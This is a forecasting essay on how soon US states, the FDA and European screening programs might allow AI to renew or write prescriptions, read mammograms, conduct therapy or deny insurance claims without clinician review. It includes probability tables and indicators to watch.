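Few people have published forecasts on this question, and none of the existing ones measures quite the right thing.

The most distant date comes from Metaculus' *When will AI independently prescribe the majority of medication in the U.S.?* (2023), a question on a public forecasting site. Its 24 forecasters estimated April 2050. The group is small, and the question opened in June 2023, well before Utah's program. The event also requires far more change than anything in the curves, because every state could allow AI to renew some prescriptions while doctors and nurses still wrote most of them.

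*What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) reports a poll of Mesko's LinkedIn followers on when the FDA might allow AI to prescribe without human intervention. Of the 348 who answered, 36 percent chose "never" and 34 percent chose two to five years. The respondents were self-selected followers of a medical futurist, so the percentages aren't a reliable measure of what doctors or the public think. The question is also worded as if the FDA decides who may prescribe, but states decide that. If Utah let Doctronic's renewals go out without review and the FDA did nothing, respondents could disagree about whether the FDA had allowed AI to prescribe.

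Mesko expects narrow uses to come first, such as renewing prescriptions for stable patients, and thinks broad prescribing across many diseases is perhaps a decade away. Optometrists and pharmacists also gained their authority one list of drugs at a time.

Emanuel and colleagues predict that autonomous AI will be technically ready for some medical tasks by 2030. Emanuel told Southwick that regulation, liability and payment must all be settled before wide use, and that none has been. Two of his co-authors have money at stake, since Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and his son Neal runs a virtual primary care company. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, objected that the paper's main claim is unproven because the studies behind it used simulated cases. The forecast may well be right about the technology, but the history of the professions suggests that the law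 could take another ten years to change.

Companies' own timetables deserve skepticism. The Associated Press reported in July 2026 that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills. By the end of September, most of the drugs on its list had still not qualified for lighter review.

No survey seems to have asked state legislators or members of licensing boards, whose expectations would be the most useful.

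### Probabilities for each type of rule

The ranges below are judgments informed by the curves, not calculated from a formula. Either end of a range would be a defensible estimate. "Unreviewed" means no clinician checks the individual case before the decision takes effect, even if someone reads a sample of cases later.

| Event | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| **Renewals:** at least one state passes a permanent law allowing unreviewed AI renewals | 60–75% | 85–95% |
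| **Renewals:** at least five states allow them, by law or waiver | 40–60% | 75–90% |
| **Renewals:** at least 25 states allow them | 3–8% | 30–50% |
| **First prescriptions:** at least five states let AI diagnose a condition and prescribe for it, unreviewed | 15–30% | 50–70% |
| **First prescriptions:** at least 25 states do | 1–3% | 15–25% |
| **Image reading:** the FDA or a national screening program in Europe lets software clear some mammograms with no radiologist | 25–40% | 65–80% |
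| **Therapy:** Illinois or Nevada amends its law to let AI conduct some therapy | 5–15% | 25–40% |
| **Insurance denials:** California, Texas or Arizona lets software deny care as medically unnecessary with no human decision | 3–8% | 10–20% |

The estimate for half the states in 2035 starts from the adoption curves of the four earlier changes, of which only pharmacists' vaccination had probably reached half the states after ten years. (The fitted curve gives optometrists' drugs 22 states at that point, but Iowa was the sixth state, which suggests that the real number was closer to eight.) One in four is a poor base rate because it comes from four cases and leaves out the failures. Utah's reliance on a contract is a reason to go lower. Ready-made bills, interested officials in several states, the prospect of Medicare payment and the speed at which AI is improving are reasons to go higher.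 Nurse practitioners were about as good in 1985 as in 1975, but legislators in 2035 will be judging much better AI systems than Utah's. Better systems would make the other arguments easier to win, though they would not be enough on their own.

**Prescription renewals** will probably lose human review in stages, task by task, as in Utah's contract, while a physician's name stays on the prescription. Regulators may accept thin evidence for a pilot. According to Medical Economics (2026), Utah officials approved Doctronic after seeing the company's comparison of its AI with physicians in 500 urgent care cases, in which the treatment plans matched 99.2 percent of the time. Urgent care differs from renewing a long-term prescription. A company paper on 500 telehealth consultations reported that the AI's diagnoses matched the doctors' only 80 percent of the time, and no independent reviewers had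 checked the paper.

For a permanent law, legislators would probably want several thousand renewals, high agreement with physicians and no known serious injury. New Jersey's legislators accepted less than that for nurses. Data on whether patients kept taking their pills and how many were hospitalized would be better evidence, but a lack of such data has rarely stopped a bill with enough support.

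The event most likely to reverse the trend is a death after the AI renewed a drug that the patient should have stopped, such as a blood thinner in someone with a bleeding ulcer. The conversation would be recorded, so a newspaper could report what the chatbot failed to ask. Commercial failure is at least as likely to end a particular program. Doctronic's first 600 renewals, at $4 each, would have brought in $2,400.

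**First prescriptions** require a diagnosis, which is where physicians have resisted most. AI will probably start with a short list of minor conditions that have safe treatments, much like the test-and-treat programs that let pharmacists handle strep throat. Acne is the first such condition in Utah. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the state's October pilots could eventually lead to care plans and medicines that no human has reviewed. Infections that a cheap test can confirm would be a natural next step, because the AI can be checked against the test result.

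Regulators would probably accept a study in which two physicians assess each case without seeing the AI's answer and a follow-up checks whether patients got better. Mesko wants prospective trials that also count drug interactions and harm in different groups of patients, and expects them to take years. A missed serious illness, such as a skin cancer that an AI treated as acne, could quickly reverse any loosening of the rules, as happened with Britain's physician associates.

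In **image reading**, one regulator or screening program can remove the human reader from part of the work without action by 50 legislatures, and FDA decisions on Pap smears and diabetic eye disease have already done so. The likely first step is to let software clear only the mammograms with the lowest risk scores. A regulator would want sensitivity and specificity above thresholds set in advance, and a count of the cancers that appear after a normal result. England's large trial will run for about three years, and researchers would then have to wait for later cancers to appear, so its most useful results may not arrive before 2030. This delay is the main reason the first range is fairly low.

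Money is becoming less of an obstacle. In July 2026 Medicare proposed a separate way to pay for diagnostic software (College of American Pathologists, *CMS proposes new payment framework for diagnostic software*, 2026). According to Bettelheim, it recognized software as a medical service in a payment rule that November. The agency is still working out what such services are worth. If a cluster of cancers were missed after a software update, radiologists would probably go back to reading every scan, at least until the maker had retested the new version.

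**Therapy** is harder to forecast, because the law may become irrelevant before anyone repeals it. Illinois and Nevada prohibit AI therapy, but many people already talk to general chatbots about their problems, and a company can describe its product as coaching or wellness. Federal programs offer another route to patients. Greenberg Traurig's *CMS and FDA unveil a digital health pilot for chronic conditions* describes TEMPO, an FDA pilot in which the agency will not enforce certain rules against selected makers of digital health devices, including the requirement to get authorization before sale. The FDA expects to choose up to ten makers in each of four areas, including behavioral health, and patients in a related Medicare program would use the devices.

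A state's ban would still apply despite the FDA's restraint, but that restraint could lead to the randomized trials, symptom scores and safety records that a legislature would want before making an exception. The first exception would most likely cover mild anxiety or insomnia under a licensed sponsor. Regulators would also want proof that the system recognizes suicidal patients and connects them with a person. A suicide after a session in which the AI missed clear warnings would stop most bills proposing such exceptions, and would probably lead other states to copy Illinois.

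The rule requiring a physician to decide **insurance denials** is the least likely to be repealed. Doctors may object to AI prescribing, but it gives patients convenience, whereas only the insurer gains when AI refuses to pay for treatment. The rule is more likely to weaken in practice than to be repealed. An insurer can give one physician thousands of recommended denials and a few seconds for each, as Cigna's doctors reportedly had, and still truthfully report that a physician decided. Most of the probability in the table comes from the possibility that Congress could override state laws on AI.

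An insurer that wanted a formal repeal of the human-review requirement would need to show that its software's denials were overturned on appeal less often than its doctors' denials. Even that would be weak evidence, since many patients never appeal. Another report of doctors signing denials in seconds would instead push legislators toward setting a minimum review time.

### Signs to watch

If Utah's office grants both of the extensions open to Doctronic, the agreement will run out in October 2028. Doctronic's prescription renewals will then stop unless the legislature writes the permission into law or the office finds another arrangement. The outcome will be the first sign of whether Utah starts the curve or becomes another Indiana.

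Before that, Doctronic has to reach the stage where renewals go out before a physician sees them. Until it does, nobody has tested unreviewed renewal. The company plans to publish peer-reviewed studies by the end of 2026, according to the Associated Press. Useful studies would report how many patients had a serious problem in the months after a renewal, as well as how often doctors agreed with the system.

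Another test will come from ARPA-H, the federal health research agency. It has awarded UpDoc up to $9.2 million to build an AI agent for heart failure with Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia (Pennic, 2026, *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*). The aim is to get FDA authorization for an autonomous system. Heart failure is much more dangerous to manage than acne, so approval would show that the FDA can set a standard for a system with many possible decisions.

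Some events should change the estimate that half the states will allow unreviewed renewals by the end of 2035, which now stands at 30 to 50 percent. These adjustments are also judgments:

| Event | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|
| Utah, Iowa, Idaho or another state passes a permanent law | Up about 10 points |
| The FDA authorizes an AI system that prescribes on its own | Up 15 to 20 points |
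| Medicare pays for AI renewals that no clinician has reviewed | Up 10 to 15 points |
| Utah lets its program lapse for lack of use | Down about 5 points |
| The press traces a death to an unreviewed renewal | Down 10 to 15 points |
| The FDA orders companies to stop until it has approved their systems | Down 15 to 20 points |

The last of these might not last long. An order to stop would cause a delay of several years, but a company that then won the FDA's approval could go to every state with better evidence than Doctronic has now.

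Hospitals' political spending was associated with looser rules for nurse practitioners, so their position on AI bills is another indicator to watch. If hospital associations start testifying for these bills, the bills will have an ally that psychologists lacked. The slower curves become more likely if hospitals stay neutral to avoid annoying their doctors.

The least visible sign of weakening is a drop in the time physicians spend on each case they approve. A state could leave its review requirement unchanged while the average review fell from three minutes to five seconds, and a count of statutes would not show the change. Companies' software could easily record review times, and a regulator could request them every month to check whether its rule still works.
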